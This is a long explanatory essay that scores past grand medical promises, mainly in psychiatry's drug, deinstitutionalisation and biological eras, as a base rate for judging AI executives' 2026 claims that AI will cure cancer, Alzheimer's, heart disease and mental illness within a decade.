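# How often grand promises of cures and new technology come true, and what that implies for claims about AI

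## What is being promised of AI in medicine, and how can a promise be scored?

Several heads of artificial-intelligence companies predict that AI will cure most major diseases within about ten years. On 10 November 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a video for prospective shareholders. In it, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026). Such a statement is a *grand promise*, meaning a public prediction, by someone with authority in a field, that a technology or programme will end or transform a major problem. Psychiatrists, geneticists and governments made many such promises about medicine in the twentieth century, and enough of their deadlines have passed that we can check how they turned out.

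Amodei then added a loose condition to his promise, saying that "if we do this right", people can create "an age of miracles". The condition may cover the four diseases or only the miracles, and "right" could mean many things. He linked it to safety, saying that the company that handles the risks well will have society's permission to operate.

Anthropic was more guarded in writing to the same investors, within about two weeks of giving them a forecast with a deadline on camera. Its seven co-founders addressed a letter to them in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026) quotes a passage in which the co-founders say they believe AI will greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that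 have plagued humanity for millennia". They named cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, but not mental illness, and the passage gives no date. Anthropic was also cautious on its web page for the share sale, where it said that AI, "if managed well", could bring cures for major diseases "within reach".

### The guess of 2024

The sentence in the video condenses an argument from *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024. The essay starts from what he calls *powerful AI*, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks and direct laboratory experiments through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer,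 but he set that question aside and counted his forecasts from the day it exists.

Amodei estimated that biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same small group of researchers tends to make them, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes at will. Amodei concluded that a shortage of talent limits progress. If AI supplied talent in bulk, the rate of discovery could rise tenfold or more. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the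 results of others.

He set different goals for different diseases. For cancer, he thought reductions of 95% or more in both new cases and deaths "seem possible", though he would not have been surprised if some rare, difficult tumours persisted. For Alzheimer's, he forecast prevention but warned that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He put heart disease under "improved treatment of most other ailments" and said that deaths from it had already fallen by more than half. Two years later he described all three as future "relics of the past", a stronger claim than he had made about any of them in 2024.

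Most mental illness, he wrote, "can probably be cured". He added at once that he is "not an expert in psychiatric disease"; his own work in neuroscience had gone into building probes to study small groups of neurons. He had in mind depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, among others, and he expected help from four directions:

- new drugs and a better grasp of the genetics
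- finer ways to measure and alter the activity of neurons
- theories of the brain that borrow from what engineers have learned about artificial networks
- better behavioural treatment, including an "AI coach"

The forecast has two steps: human scientists working without AI would be on track to cure or prevent most mental illness within a hundred years, and AI would compress that century of progress into five to ten years. The second step requires the top of Amodei's general range, since a tenfold speed-up over five years yields only fifty years of progress.

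Amodei hedged throughout the essay. He was describing a world in which "everything goes right", called his list of results "not based on any rigorous methodology", and expected it to prove wrong in its details. He wrote that, on an aggressive timetable, all of it might come true in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036, so the outer deadline has not moved. But the newer claim omits the word "probably" and the condition that powerful AI must arrive first.

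Between the two statements, on 15 August 2026, Amodei conceded on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026), he added that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché, that most people find it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

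He did not withdraw the forecast. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes another of his posts, in which he wrote that it will be "possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", even if that sounds crazy to biologists. This is a weaker claim than the one in the video, because a disease can persist after a cure exists if patients cannot afford it or never see a doctor. Amodei had drawn this distinction in 2024, when he wrote that the worldwide eradication of infectious disease depends on questions of poverty and inequality.

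Other AI leaders have made similar promises. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI could help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not". He has also spoken of an "end of disease" and of cutting drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks, as Shrivastav reported in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. He points to his company's program AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made a more modest prediction in early November 2026. He expects AI to make significant strides in health, including the treatment of disease, within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

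### The replies

Doctors and drug-company executives answered the video within two days. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years. The American cardiologist Eric Topol also wrote that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible". He does not distrust the technology in general, since he wished the promise would come true and described himself as "very optimistic about the impact of AI for improving health". David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, was milder: "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely." He is excited about AI in his industry but expects progress to be "steady and incremental". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, collected these two posts and many harsher ones. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes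 latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) called the part about mental illness "absolute fantasy".

"Impossible" and "not likely" are also forecasts, with the same deadline as Amodei's, but they differ in strength. Ricks would lose little credibility if Amodei's forecast came true for one of the four diseases by 2036. Lauterbach and Topol left themselves less room for error, although both spoke of the diseases together and would still be right if it came true for only one.

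Part of the disagreement is about how much is known about biology. Ricks called the map of biology "still largely a blank page", and Rich Law, whom Marcus also quoted, estimated that data exist for less than 1% of biology. Amodei had granted in 2024 that good data are scarce, but he pictures AI designing the instruments and running the experiments that would produce new data, rather than sifting existing data. The objection therefore holds only if that picture is wrong. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed the forecasts as "complete BS". Vertex had assessed about 50 AI firms on the analysis of 10,000 compounds, Shrivastav reported, and none of them had produced a viable drug on its own. That is a poor record for those firms, but it is weak evidence about the far stronger system that Amodei assumes.

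The objection about time is harder to answer. Ricks calls "randomized human proof", meaning trials that assign patients to a treatment by chance, the "long pole in the tent", the step that determines how long the whole job takes. Amodei had already argued that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect gets through much faster.

Two further objections concern what a cure would consist of. Catherine Young of Harvard's school of public health, whom Huffington quoted, counts more than 200 distinct diseases under the name of cancer, each with its own biology. Amodei had himself called cancer "extremely varied and adaptive" and probably the hardest of his targets. Huffington herself argues that the way people live, not their genes, drives an estimated 80% of chronic disease and early death, and that no machine can change human nature. Her argument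 has some force for heart disease, but it is weaker than it looks because a drug can act on the results of habits. As Amodei noted in 2024, the GLP-1 medicines, which reduce appetite, have already made major progress against obesity and diabetes.

None of these people is neutral. Amodei was selling shares, and Ricks and Leiden run companies whose methods he proposes to transform. We can't tell who is right from their interests, or from their expertise, since there are experts on both sides.

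### Two ways to judge a forecast

Before the video appeared, Topol had given a different reason for doubt, based on how often such things have happened before rather than on proteins or trial design. He said that doctors have no cure for diabetes, Alzheimer's or heart disease, and that "there's no precedent" for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years.

Predicting in that way, from how comparable past cases turned out, is called taking the *outside view*. Those cases are the *reference class*, and the share of them in which the event happened is the *base rate*. Taking the *inside view* means reasoning from the details of the case at hand, such as what the new tool can do, who will use it and which obstacles remain. Most of Amodei's essay takes the inside view, but he also used some outside view when he noted, for instance, that death rates from cancer have been falling by about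 2% a year for decades and that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century.

An invented example shows how the two views can lead to different estimates. Suppose research leaders have promised 50 times to defeat a named disease within ten years, and succeeded 5 times. The base rate is 10%. A scientist with a promising new method studies the details and puts the chance of the next promise coming true at 70%. Someone taking the outside view starts at 10% and asks what makes this method better than those of the previous 50 teams, most of whom also had promising methods.

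The answer depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Suppose that 8 of the 50 promises concerned an infection with a known cause, and that 4 of those 8 came true but only 1 of the other 42 did. The base rate is then 50% for infections and about 2% for the rest. A promise to cure depression belongs in the second group. Someone who believes that powerful AI has no precedent will object that the promise belongs in neither group. That objection deserves a proper answer, because a base rate is informative only to the extent that the old cases resemble the new one.

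### What makes a promise scorable

Nobody can count successes without deciding what a success is. A promise that others can check has an outcome (what will happen), a threshold (how much of it is enough) and a date. "Deaths from stroke will fall by half by 2040" has all three. Once a promise has them, it can receive one of these scores:

- **Kept**: the outcome arrived, at the threshold, by the date.
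- **Kept late**: the outcome arrived in full, but after the date.
- **Partly kept**: by the date, a substantial and measurable part of the outcome had arrived.
- **Missed**: the date passed with little or nothing of the outcome to show.
- **Still open**: the date lies in the future.
- **Too vague to score**: the promise lacks an outcome, a threshold or a date, and no fair reading of the words supplies it.

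Choosing between "partly kept" and "missed" takes judgement. Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer-medicine company and one of the people who answered the video, thinks a realistic aim is "turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease people live with, like HIV". Achieving that by 2036 would be a major medical advance, but the promise that cancer will be a relic would be only "partly kept", because patients would still have cancer and still need treatment.

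A promise hedged with "probably" or "I think" gets the same score as a plain one. A single failure doesn't prove the hedged promise wrong, because an event that is 70% likely fails to happen three times in ten. The hedge counts later, when we look at many promises together. Well over half of those that carried a "probably" should have come true.

The speaker's motive should not affect the score. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei spoke about his father and a treatment that had come too late (Singh, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, 2026). Some listeners may hear sincerity in that and others salesmanship, but neither interpretation changes whether patients will be well or ill in 2036.

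The promises about AI and medicine vary a good deal in precision:

| Promise | Outcome | Threshold | Date | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024, on cancer | Fewer new cases and deaths | 95% or more | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | Still open |
| Amodei, October 2024, on mental illness | Cure | "Most" | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | Still open |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Four diseases become "relics of the past" | None stated | Before November 2036 | Still open |
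| Anthropic's founders, October 2026 | Cures for major diseases | None stated | None | Too vague to score |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Cure of disease | All of it | About 2035 | Still open |
| Brockman, November 2026 | Strides in treating disease | None stated | November 2027 to May 2028 | Too vague to score |

Brockman's promise has the nearest date but is among the least useful, because almost any new drug could count as a stride. Hassabis hedged with "maybe", but a miss will be easy to recognise because his claim covers "all disease".

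Amodei's 2026 statement sets a calendar date, which makes its timing clearer than that of his earlier one. Its threshold is vaguer, because "relics" could mean several things. In 2024 he hoped that disease would one day sound to his friends' children as scurvy, smallpox and bubonic plague sound to adults now. Smallpox has vanished from nature, while scurvy and plague still occur in small numbers, so a relic could be either extinct or very rare, but a mere improvement would not be enough. Deaths from heart disease had already halved when Amodei listed it among the diseases to be overcome, and another halving would hardly make it a relic. The one figure he has given, a 95% reduction for cancer, is a fair threshold to borrow for heart disease and Alzheimer's too. This makes the 2026 statement scorable, though very demanding.

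The essay's outcomes are more exact, but its deadline is less so. Its five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, and no one has the authority to declare that it has arrived. If the period passed without the cures, a defender could say that the AI of the day had not yet met the definition. The fair remedy is to agree on a starting date early, before anyone knows which date would suit them.

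Mental illness is the hardest of the four to score. A *cure* is lasting freedom from an illness without continued treatment. *Remission* means that symptoms are below a set threshold, possibly only for as long as the treatment lasts. A person whose depression lifts while she takes a daily tablet, and returns when she stops, is in remission while taking it but has not been cured. Amodei switches between the two standards in his essay. He wrote that most mental illness can be "cured", then that conditions such as depression and schizophrenia can be "very effectively treated", and in his summary that AI will vastly improve treatment "or even cure" most of it. "Most" could refer to diagnoses or to patients. Anyone scoring the promise in the 2030s should use the word "cured", which he used first and which the video made stronger.

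His argument about mental illness also depends more on an assumption about past progress than his argument about cancer does. He could point to decades of falling cancer death rates, but for mental illness he offered no such trend, only a guess that a century of ordinary research would be enough. The AI speed-up would multiply psychiatry's actual rate of progress, whatever that is. There are records of how fast the field has moved since its first effective drugs in the 1950s, and of the cures psychiatrists expected along the way.

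## How did the promises of psychiatry's drug era turn out?

Psychiatrists announced cures before they had any useful drugs, and two of those cures won Nobel Prizes. The first was for general paresis, a late stage of syphilis that destroys the brain. It was a common reason for entering an asylum, and it usually killed within a few years. Doctors had noticed since antiquity that a fever sometimes relieves insanity, so in 1917 the Viennese psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg gave malaria to nine patients with paresis, knowing he could stop the malaria with quinine. Three of them recovered almost completely. Ten years later, Wernstedt (1927) said in *Award ceremony speech* that about 30% of patients became well enough to work after this treatment, against about 1% before. But the 1% came from patients in earlier years, and doctors may have chosen stronger patients for such a harsh treatment.

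The second prize went to the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz in 1949 for lobotomy, an operation that cuts the connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. Olivecrona, in *Award ceremony speech* (1949), called it "one of the most important discoveries ever made in psychiatric therapy". He said the great majority of patients with depression or obsessions had recovered and could work. He knew the operation changed people's personalities, but thought this might matter little in someone who was already a complete invalid. The Nobel Foundation now acknowledges on its page *Egas Moniz* that the changes could be serious, and that surgeons operated far less once drugs arrived in the 1950s.

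Both speeches described past results, so they contain no forecast to score. They matter here because psychiatrists later welcomed the first drugs based on the same kind of evidence, a doctor's account of how his own patients had done.

General paresis did largely disappear, but only after researchers had found its cause. *Six articles from the new book Every Other Bed*, by the campaigner Gorman in the mid-1950s, recounts that in 1877 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing blamed the disease on drink, too many Virginia cigars, excessive love-making and the strain of earning a living. In 1898 the eminent pathologist Rudolf Virchow still denied that syphilis could be responsible. Researchers found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of dead patients in 1913, and doctors began to kill it with penicillin in the 1940s. Mary Lasker, who lobbied for medical research, said in a 1963 interview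 (Columbia University Libraries, 2006) that penicillin had sharply reduced the number of people entering mental hospitals with paresis. Niacin, a vitamin, had done the same for pellagra, a deficiency disease that can cause dementia.

Each of these illnesses had a single cause that a doctor could remove. Paresis therefore belongs in the same reference class as the infections, even though its victims filled asylums. Nobody had found a comparable cause for schizophrenia or depression when the drug era began.

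### Drugs found by accident

Nobody designed the first psychiatric drugs from a theory of what goes wrong in the brain. The French military surgeon Henri Laborit was looking for a better anaesthetic in the early 1950s when he tried chlorpromazine. It made his patients remarkably calm without putting them to sleep, and he told his psychiatric colleagues about it, according to Distillations' *Mind and Matter* (2013). In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade injected guinea pigs with a lithium salt, which he had chosen mainly because it dissolved well. The animals became placid, and he then tried lithium on patients with mania.

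The first two antidepressants came about in much the same way. Doctors treating tuberculosis with iproniazid noticed that it cheered patients up. Nathan Kline, the research director of Rockland State Hospital in New York, tried it because the new tranquillisers did little for severe depression. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Kline, Nathan*, withdrawn patients who had spent years in the hospital became more alert and sociable within five weeks. In Switzerland, Roland Kuhn tested imipramine, hoping to find another chlorpromazine. Imipramine did little for schizophrenia, but some of his depressed patients improved markedly.

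Most antidepressants and antipsychotics in use today act on the same chemical messengers in the brain as the first ones did, though a few drugs with new mechanisms have come out since 2019. Those first drugs were found by luck within about ten years of each other, so the pace of discovery was little help in predicting when the next one would come.

### What doctors, companies and the press expected

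American mental hospitals were in a desperate state when the drugs arrived. Gorman counted more than 700,000 beds in them, about half of all hospital beds in the country, and the number of patients in public mental hospitals was growing by 12,000 to 16,000 a year. The average patient in a state hospital stayed eight years.

In March 1955 TIME's *New Era in Psychiatry* announced that the treatment of mental illness was "in the throes of a revolution". It included results from two doctors, neither of whom had a comparison group. Heinz Lehmann in Montreal had given chlorpromazine to 77 patients with mania, and 37 of them had gone home "recovered". Dean Tasher, at a state hospital in Illinois, had given reserpine, a drug from the snakeroot plant, to 82 women who had depended on regular electric shocks. He had discharged 59 of them or would do so once they had a home to go to.

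TIME also reported that even the keenest advocates thought the drugs alone "probably do not cure anything" and that they were "not going to empty the state hospitals". Psychiatrists on the back wards told the magazine they would have to wait at least five years after a discharge before claiming a cure.

Some headlines and advertisements were less careful. Twelve days later, Science News published *May Cure Mental Disease* (1955). Smith, Kline & French sold chlorpromazine in America as Thorazine, and a 1956 advertisement offered it for the "severe upset of the menopausal patient", a use far removed from treating psychosis. Click Americana's *See how Thorazine, one of the first antipsychotics* reproduces the advertisement beside an April 1955 newspaper report in which psychiatrists in Pittsburgh doubted that the era of "pills for mental ills" had come or ever would.

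Kline made both extravagant and modest predictions. On 16 February 1956 he told a committee of Congress that drugs for the mind might prove "of equal or greater importance than the introduction of atomic power" (Kline (1956), in *A Proposal for the Technical Evaluation of Psychiatric Drugs*). But he estimated that proper use of the existing drugs would allow only 5% of the chronic schizophrenic patients in hospitals to leave. He based this estimate on his own wards, where 64% of the patients who had been in hospital for less than a year improved markedly on the drugs, but only 6.5% of those who had been there for more than five years did. About a third of the gains did not last. He admitted that "what we do not know is much greater than what we do know", and asked for a million dollars to test the drugs against placebos in five hospitals.

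About two years later, he made broader predictions to drug manufacturers. TIME reported that he foresaw drugs to slow or repair the damage in ageing brains, let people recall exactly what they wanted, and save everyone three or four hours of sleep a night. He said only that these would come "eventually", and without a deadline the predictions can't be scored. Nearly seventy years on, people still can't buy perfect recall or safely do without half their sleep. By 1966, according to *The Introduction of Neuroleptics*, a retrospective in the journal *Psychiatric Services*, he was saying "We have the cure for schizophrenia".

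### What the first controlled trials found

By then psychiatrists had better evidence than ward reports. The most reliable studies were double-blind: neither the patients nor the doctors rating them knew who was getting the drug and who was getting a *placebo*, an identical tablet without the drug. *A Study of the Influence of Experimental Design on Clinical Outcome* compared 35 early studies of chlorpromazine in long-stay patients with schizophrenia. Improvement rates were significantly lower in the double-blind, placebo-controlled studies than in the others, so part of the early success came from the raters' hopes.

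The drugs still did well in the kind of nationwide trial Kline had asked for. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the US government's mental health research agency, organised the trial and published it in 1964. Katz recalls in *National Institute of Mental Health Collaborative Studies in Psychopharmacology* that Jonathan Cole, Gerald Klerman and Solomon Goldberg led it in a deliberate mixture of public, private and university hospitals. The 463 patients, all with acute schizophrenia, took chlorpromazine, one of two related drugs or a placebo for six weeks. Of the patients on a drug, 61% were much improved, against 22% on placebo, so roughly four in ten owed a large improvement to the drug. That is a big effect by the standards of psychiatry, though almost as many took a drug without improving much.

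Six weeks is too short to show whether a drug has cured anyone, so doctors had to see what happened when patients stopped taking it. *A Clinical and Socio-Cultural Study of 200 Psychiatric Patients Started on Chlorpromazine* followed its patients for ten and a half years, and nearly three-quarters had symptoms again after they stopped taking the drug. Most of them improved again when they went back to it. Chlorpromazine was controlling their illnesses, much as insulin controls diabetes. Kline's 1966 remark was therefore wrong by the ordinary meaning of "cure", and the evidence against it was available at about the time he made it.

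### Kennedy's forecast and the emptying of the hospitals

On 5 February 1963, President John F. Kennedy turned the psychiatrists' hopes into national policy. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Mental Illness and Mental Retardation* (Kennedy, 1963), he said that "within a decade or two" the country could cut the number of patients in custodial care by 50% or more. State mental hospitals then held 530,000 people, so this meant 265,000 or fewer by some point between 1973 and 1983. Few promises in this field specify an outcome, a threshold and a date, as this one does.

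He based his case on "new knowledge and new drugs", which he said allowed doctors to treat most mentally ill people quickly and near their homes. He pointed out that two out of three people with schizophrenia could leave hospital within six months, whereas the average stay was 11 years. In 11 states, seven out of ten newly admitted patients with schizophrenia had gone home within nine months. His case was weaker for the 45% of state hospital patients who had already been there for ten years or more. Kline's table had shown seven years earlier that patients with such long stays were the least likely to improve.

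Kennedy wanted a network of community mental health centres to take over from the hospitals. Each would combine emergency care, outpatient treatment, day care and rehabilitation. The federal government would pay 45% to 75% of building costs and, at first, up to 75% of staff costs. This staff funding would then shrink, and end after slightly more than four years. Kennedy thought lasting federal subsidies "neither necessary nor desirable", because patients' fees, insurance, charities and the states would pay instead. He hoped the plan would make services "readily accessible to all" within a few years.

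The hospitals emptied slowly at first. Their population peaked at about 559,000 in 1955, by the NIMH's count. In 1963 Mary Lasker said it had fallen by 43,000 since the peak, and about a year later Kline put the fall since 1956 at 54,000, or about a tenth. He argued in TIME that the true gain was 136,000, because the population would have risen by 82,000 if the old trend had continued. That method is reasonable, but it credits the drugs with the whole change in the trend, when hospitals were also adopting open wards and outpatient clinics.

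Some enthusiasts had expected more. Lasker recalled an estimate from 1954 that about 20% of patients could leave if hospitals used reserpine properly (Columbia University Libraries). She concluded that too many states were not using the drugs energetically enough, a complaint TIME had reported from Kline a couple of years earlier. Lasker and Kline may have been partly right, since she knew of some 20 states where patient numbers had dropped by 10% to 15% and of others where they had barely moved. But she gave no figures for how much each state used the drugs, and without them almost any disappointing result could be blamed on too little use.

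Then the decline accelerated. The state hospitals held fewer than 200,000 people by the mid-1970s and fewer than 160,000 by 1980. The country had reached Kennedy's number well within his two decades. The drugs helped by allowing many people to live outside hospital, but they had been on the market for ten years before the steep part of the fall began. Money probably mattered more by then. From 1965 the new federal programmes Medicare and Medicaid helped to pay for old people in nursing homes, but Medicaid did not pay for most working-age adults in mental hospitals, so states could save a great deal by moving patients out. Courts and legislatures also made it harder to commit people against their will.

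Only some of the care that was supposed to replace the hospitals was provided. Planners eventually envisaged about 1,500 centres, one for each district of the country, but only about half opened. The states were meant to support them after the federal money ran out, but "that support by and large never came through", the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum told Medical Xpress (2013). In the 1980s, under President Reagan, Congress turned the remaining federal funding into a grant that states could spend on mental health as they chose. Robert Drake, a psychiatrist at Dartmouth College, added that states in a budget crisis find mental health the easiest thing to cut.

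Before Kennedy spoke, TIME had reported in about 1961 that most community clinics refused to take people who had been in state hospitals. Many of the new centres likewise served people with milder troubles, and former hospital patients ended up in nursing homes, in boarding houses, on the street or in jail.

Kennedy described hospitals with less than one psychiatrist for every 360 patients, and nearly a fifth of the buildings were fire and health hazards, so it would be wrong to conclude that the patients should have stayed there. But he wanted all but a small proportion of patients to return to "useful life", and the number of occupied beds could fall without that happening. A promise about AI could be misjudged in the same way if somebody counted new drugs or diagnoses instead of checking how patients were doing.

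### What the drugs do, by later measurement

Researchers can now say how much the average patient gains from a drug, which nobody could do in the 1950s. They express the gain as an *effect size*, the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely patients' scores spread around the average. The average patient on the drug does better than half of the placebo group at an effect size of zero, and better than about 69% of it at 0.5.

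*Sixty Years of Placebo-Controlled Antipsychotic Drug Trials in Acute Schizophrenia* (Leucht et al., 2017) combined 167 double-blind trials with 28,102 participants. The effect size was 0.47, which fell to 0.38 after the researchers adjusted for the tendency of small and disappointing trials to go unpublished. About 51% of patients on a drug improved at least slightly, compared with 30% on placebo. For a good response, roughly a halving of symptoms, the figures were 23% and 14%.

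These results look much weaker than those of 1964. One likely reason is that the participants in the later review had been ill for 13 years on average, so they were harder to help. People on placebo have also tended to improve more in recent trials, which narrows the gap between drug and placebo. The review also leaves out clozapine, which may be the most effective of the drugs, and trials of whether staying on a drug prevents relapse. Including these would make the drugs look better.

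The trend over time matters more than the average for a forecast about AI. The response to antipsychotics stayed about the same in trials published between 1955 and 2016. Amodei's forecast for mental illness depends on steady progress that AI can speed up, and by this measure antipsychotics made almost none in their first sixty years. The comparison is rough because newer drugs have different side effects and psychiatry has other treatments. Powerful AI might also find what the field has missed, but then it would have to do something new rather than speed up past improvement.

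Antidepressants have a similar record. Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, combined 522 trials with 116,477 participants in a *network meta-analysis*. This method can compare two drugs that were never tested in the same trial if both were tested against a common treatment. For example, if drug A beats placebo by more than drug B does, that is indirect evidence that A is better than B. All 21 drugs worked better than placebo, with an overall effect size of 0.30. If symptoms halved in 35 out of 100 patients on placebo, they would halve in about 53 on amitriptyline, the most effective drug, and about 42 on reboxetine, the least effective. Drug companies funded 78% of the trials, and most trials lasted about eight weeks. Cipriani and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate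 at best.

A small average benefit could mean that the drugs cured a few people and failed many others. *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response* (Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle, 2023) examined this possibility using data on 57,313 people with severe depression, from 232 trials that companies had submitted to the US drug regulator. It ranked the outcomes in the drug and placebo groups from best to worst and compared the groups at each rank. The drug group did better at every point, by 3% to 14%. That fits a modest benefit for many people better than a dramatic one for a few, although the conclusion depends heavily on statistical assumptions.

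### How many people recover if they keep trying?

A patient who isn't helped by one antidepressant can try another, so trials of a single drug may understate what treatment achieves. The NIMH spent $35 million on a trial of successive treatments, Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression (STAR\*D). It enrolled 4,041 patients from ordinary clinics and started them all on the antidepressant citalopram. Those who did not recover could switch to another treatment or add one, for up to four rounds of about three months each. According to *Systematic review of structured care pathways in major depressive disorder*, the investigators reported in 2006 that the cumulative remission rate was 37% after the first round, 56% after the second, 62% after the third and 67% after the fourth. Psychiatrists and journalists have repeated for years that about 70% of patients get well by the fourth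 attempt.

Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, reanalyzed the individual patients' data and found a remission rate of 35.0%. The original protocol called for outside raters to score patients' depression by telephone, without knowing which treatment they had received. The 2006 summary instead used a questionnaire that patients completed at the clinic. It also included 99 patients who already scored as recovered on the outside raters' scale at the start. The 67% was an estimate of the rate if nobody had dropped out, assuming that patients who left would have recovered as often as those who stayed. When Pigott and colleagues used the clinic questionnaire to fill in missing ratings, their figure rose to 41.3%.

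Rush and colleagues, the original investigators, defended their number in *The STAR\*D Data Remain Strong* (2023). They objected that Pigott and colleagues had used rules made up afterwards to remove 941 patients, many of whom had improved a great deal. Rush and colleagues had preferred the questionnaire because patients filled it in at every visit, so it included people who left early and never had a final telephone rating. They also thought 35% implausible because the first round alone had brought 28% into remission by the telephone scale, so the other three rounds together would have added only seven points.

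That last argument is weaker than it looks. Of the 3,671 patients in the 2006 summary, only 1,439 went on to a second round. If a quarter of those recovered, they would add about ten points, bringing the total to 38%. A recovery rate between 35% and 41% is therefore believable for the people who began treatment. The 67% figure describes a hypothetical group in which everyone continues treatment to the end. A doctor might fairly use it to encourage a patient, but it should not have become the standard description of the trial. Neither figure shows how many people the drugs made well, because the trial had no placebo group and depression often lifts by itself.

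Few of the recoveries lasted. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 441 patients who had added a second drug to citalopram. About 25% reached remission, but only 5% to 12.5% reached it and stayed well through the following year, depending on the drug and on how strictly missing check-ups are counted. The paper comes from the same group of critics, and its patients had already failed to recover on one drug, so one would expect poor results. Patients were also free to keep taking their medicine during the follow-up year, so the trial can't show how many of those who stayed well were cured.

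In the table below, Kline's estimate of 5% counts as kept, although he gave no date. He was speaking of drugs already on sale, so it is fair to assume he meant within a few years. Kennedy's promise of community services counts as partly kept only if we allow the full two decades.

| Promise | Who and when | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs could free 5% of chronic schizophrenic patients | Kline, February 1956 | None stated; a few years on a fair reading | Discharges from one of his buildings tripled; state hospitals held about 10% fewer people by 1964 | Kept |
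| Drugs for ageing brains, recall at will and less sleep | Kline, about 1958 | "Eventually" | No drug does what he described | Too vague to score |
| Half as many patients in custodial care | Kennedy, February 1963 | 1973 to 1983 | Fewer than half remained by the mid-1970s | Kept |
| Community services within reach of everyone | Kennedy, February 1963 | "Within a few years"; 1983 at the latest | About half of the planned centres opened, without lasting funds | Partly kept |
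| "Useful life" for all but a small proportion | Kennedy, February 1963 | 1983 at the latest | Nobody had defined or measured it | Too vague to score |
| A cure for schizophrenia, already in hand | Kline, 1966 | Immediate | Symptoms returned in most patients who stopped the drug | Missed |

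## How did the promises of brain science and genetics turn out in psychiatry?

Around 1980 the leaders of American psychiatry began to describe mental illnesses as diseases of the brain, and expected laboratories to explain them. For a generation before that, most of them had followed Freud and looked for causes in childhood, the family and society. In *The Mind Fixers*, a series about this change that won a Pulitzer Prize, the journalist Jon Franklin wrote that psychiatrists had been quietly "teasing out the chemical formulas" of the mind and that their work was producing results.

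In *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution*, Harrington (2023) argues that no major discovery lay behind psychiatry's turn from Freudian ideas to biology. The drugs that the new leaders praised were already thirty years old. The best research on how those drugs alter the brain's chemical messengers dated from the 1950s and early 1960s, when the Freudians were in charge and nobody announced a revolution.

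Harrington, a historian of science at Harvard, thinks the Freudians lost their dominance of psychiatry because they had claimed too much. They had offered psychiatry as a remedy for poverty, crime and even war. By the 1970s, patients discharged from the state hospitals were living on the streets, gay activists were picketing psychiatrists' meetings, and insurers were asking why they should pay doctors who took little interest in disease. Psychoanalysts had also blamed parents, especially mothers, for their children's schizophrenia. In 1979 some of these families founded a national alliance, which lobbied hard for biological research. Three years later the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey assured them that schizophrenia was "now definitively known" to be a brain disease.

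Harrington is right about treatments, but she slightly understates the scientific findings. In 1976 Eve Johnstone and colleagues in London used the new CT scanner on 17 long-stay patients with schizophrenia and found that the fluid-filled spaces in their brains were larger than in healthy people. Later studies confirmed this, but the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to diagnose anyone from a scan, so the finding changed nothing for patients. The biological psychiatrists had won control of their field mainly because of results they still expected to get.

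### A blood test and two genes

The first of these results was to be a *biomarker*, a measurable bodily sign that identifies a disease or predicts its course. Dexamethasone, an artificial hormone, makes a healthy body produce less of the stress hormone cortisol, but in many severely depressed people cortisol stays high. Carroll and colleagues (1981) reported in *A specific laboratory test for the diagnosis of melancholia* that a dexamethasone tablet at night and blood samples the next day identified 67% of patients with melancholia, a severe form of depression. The test came out normal in 96% of the people without it.

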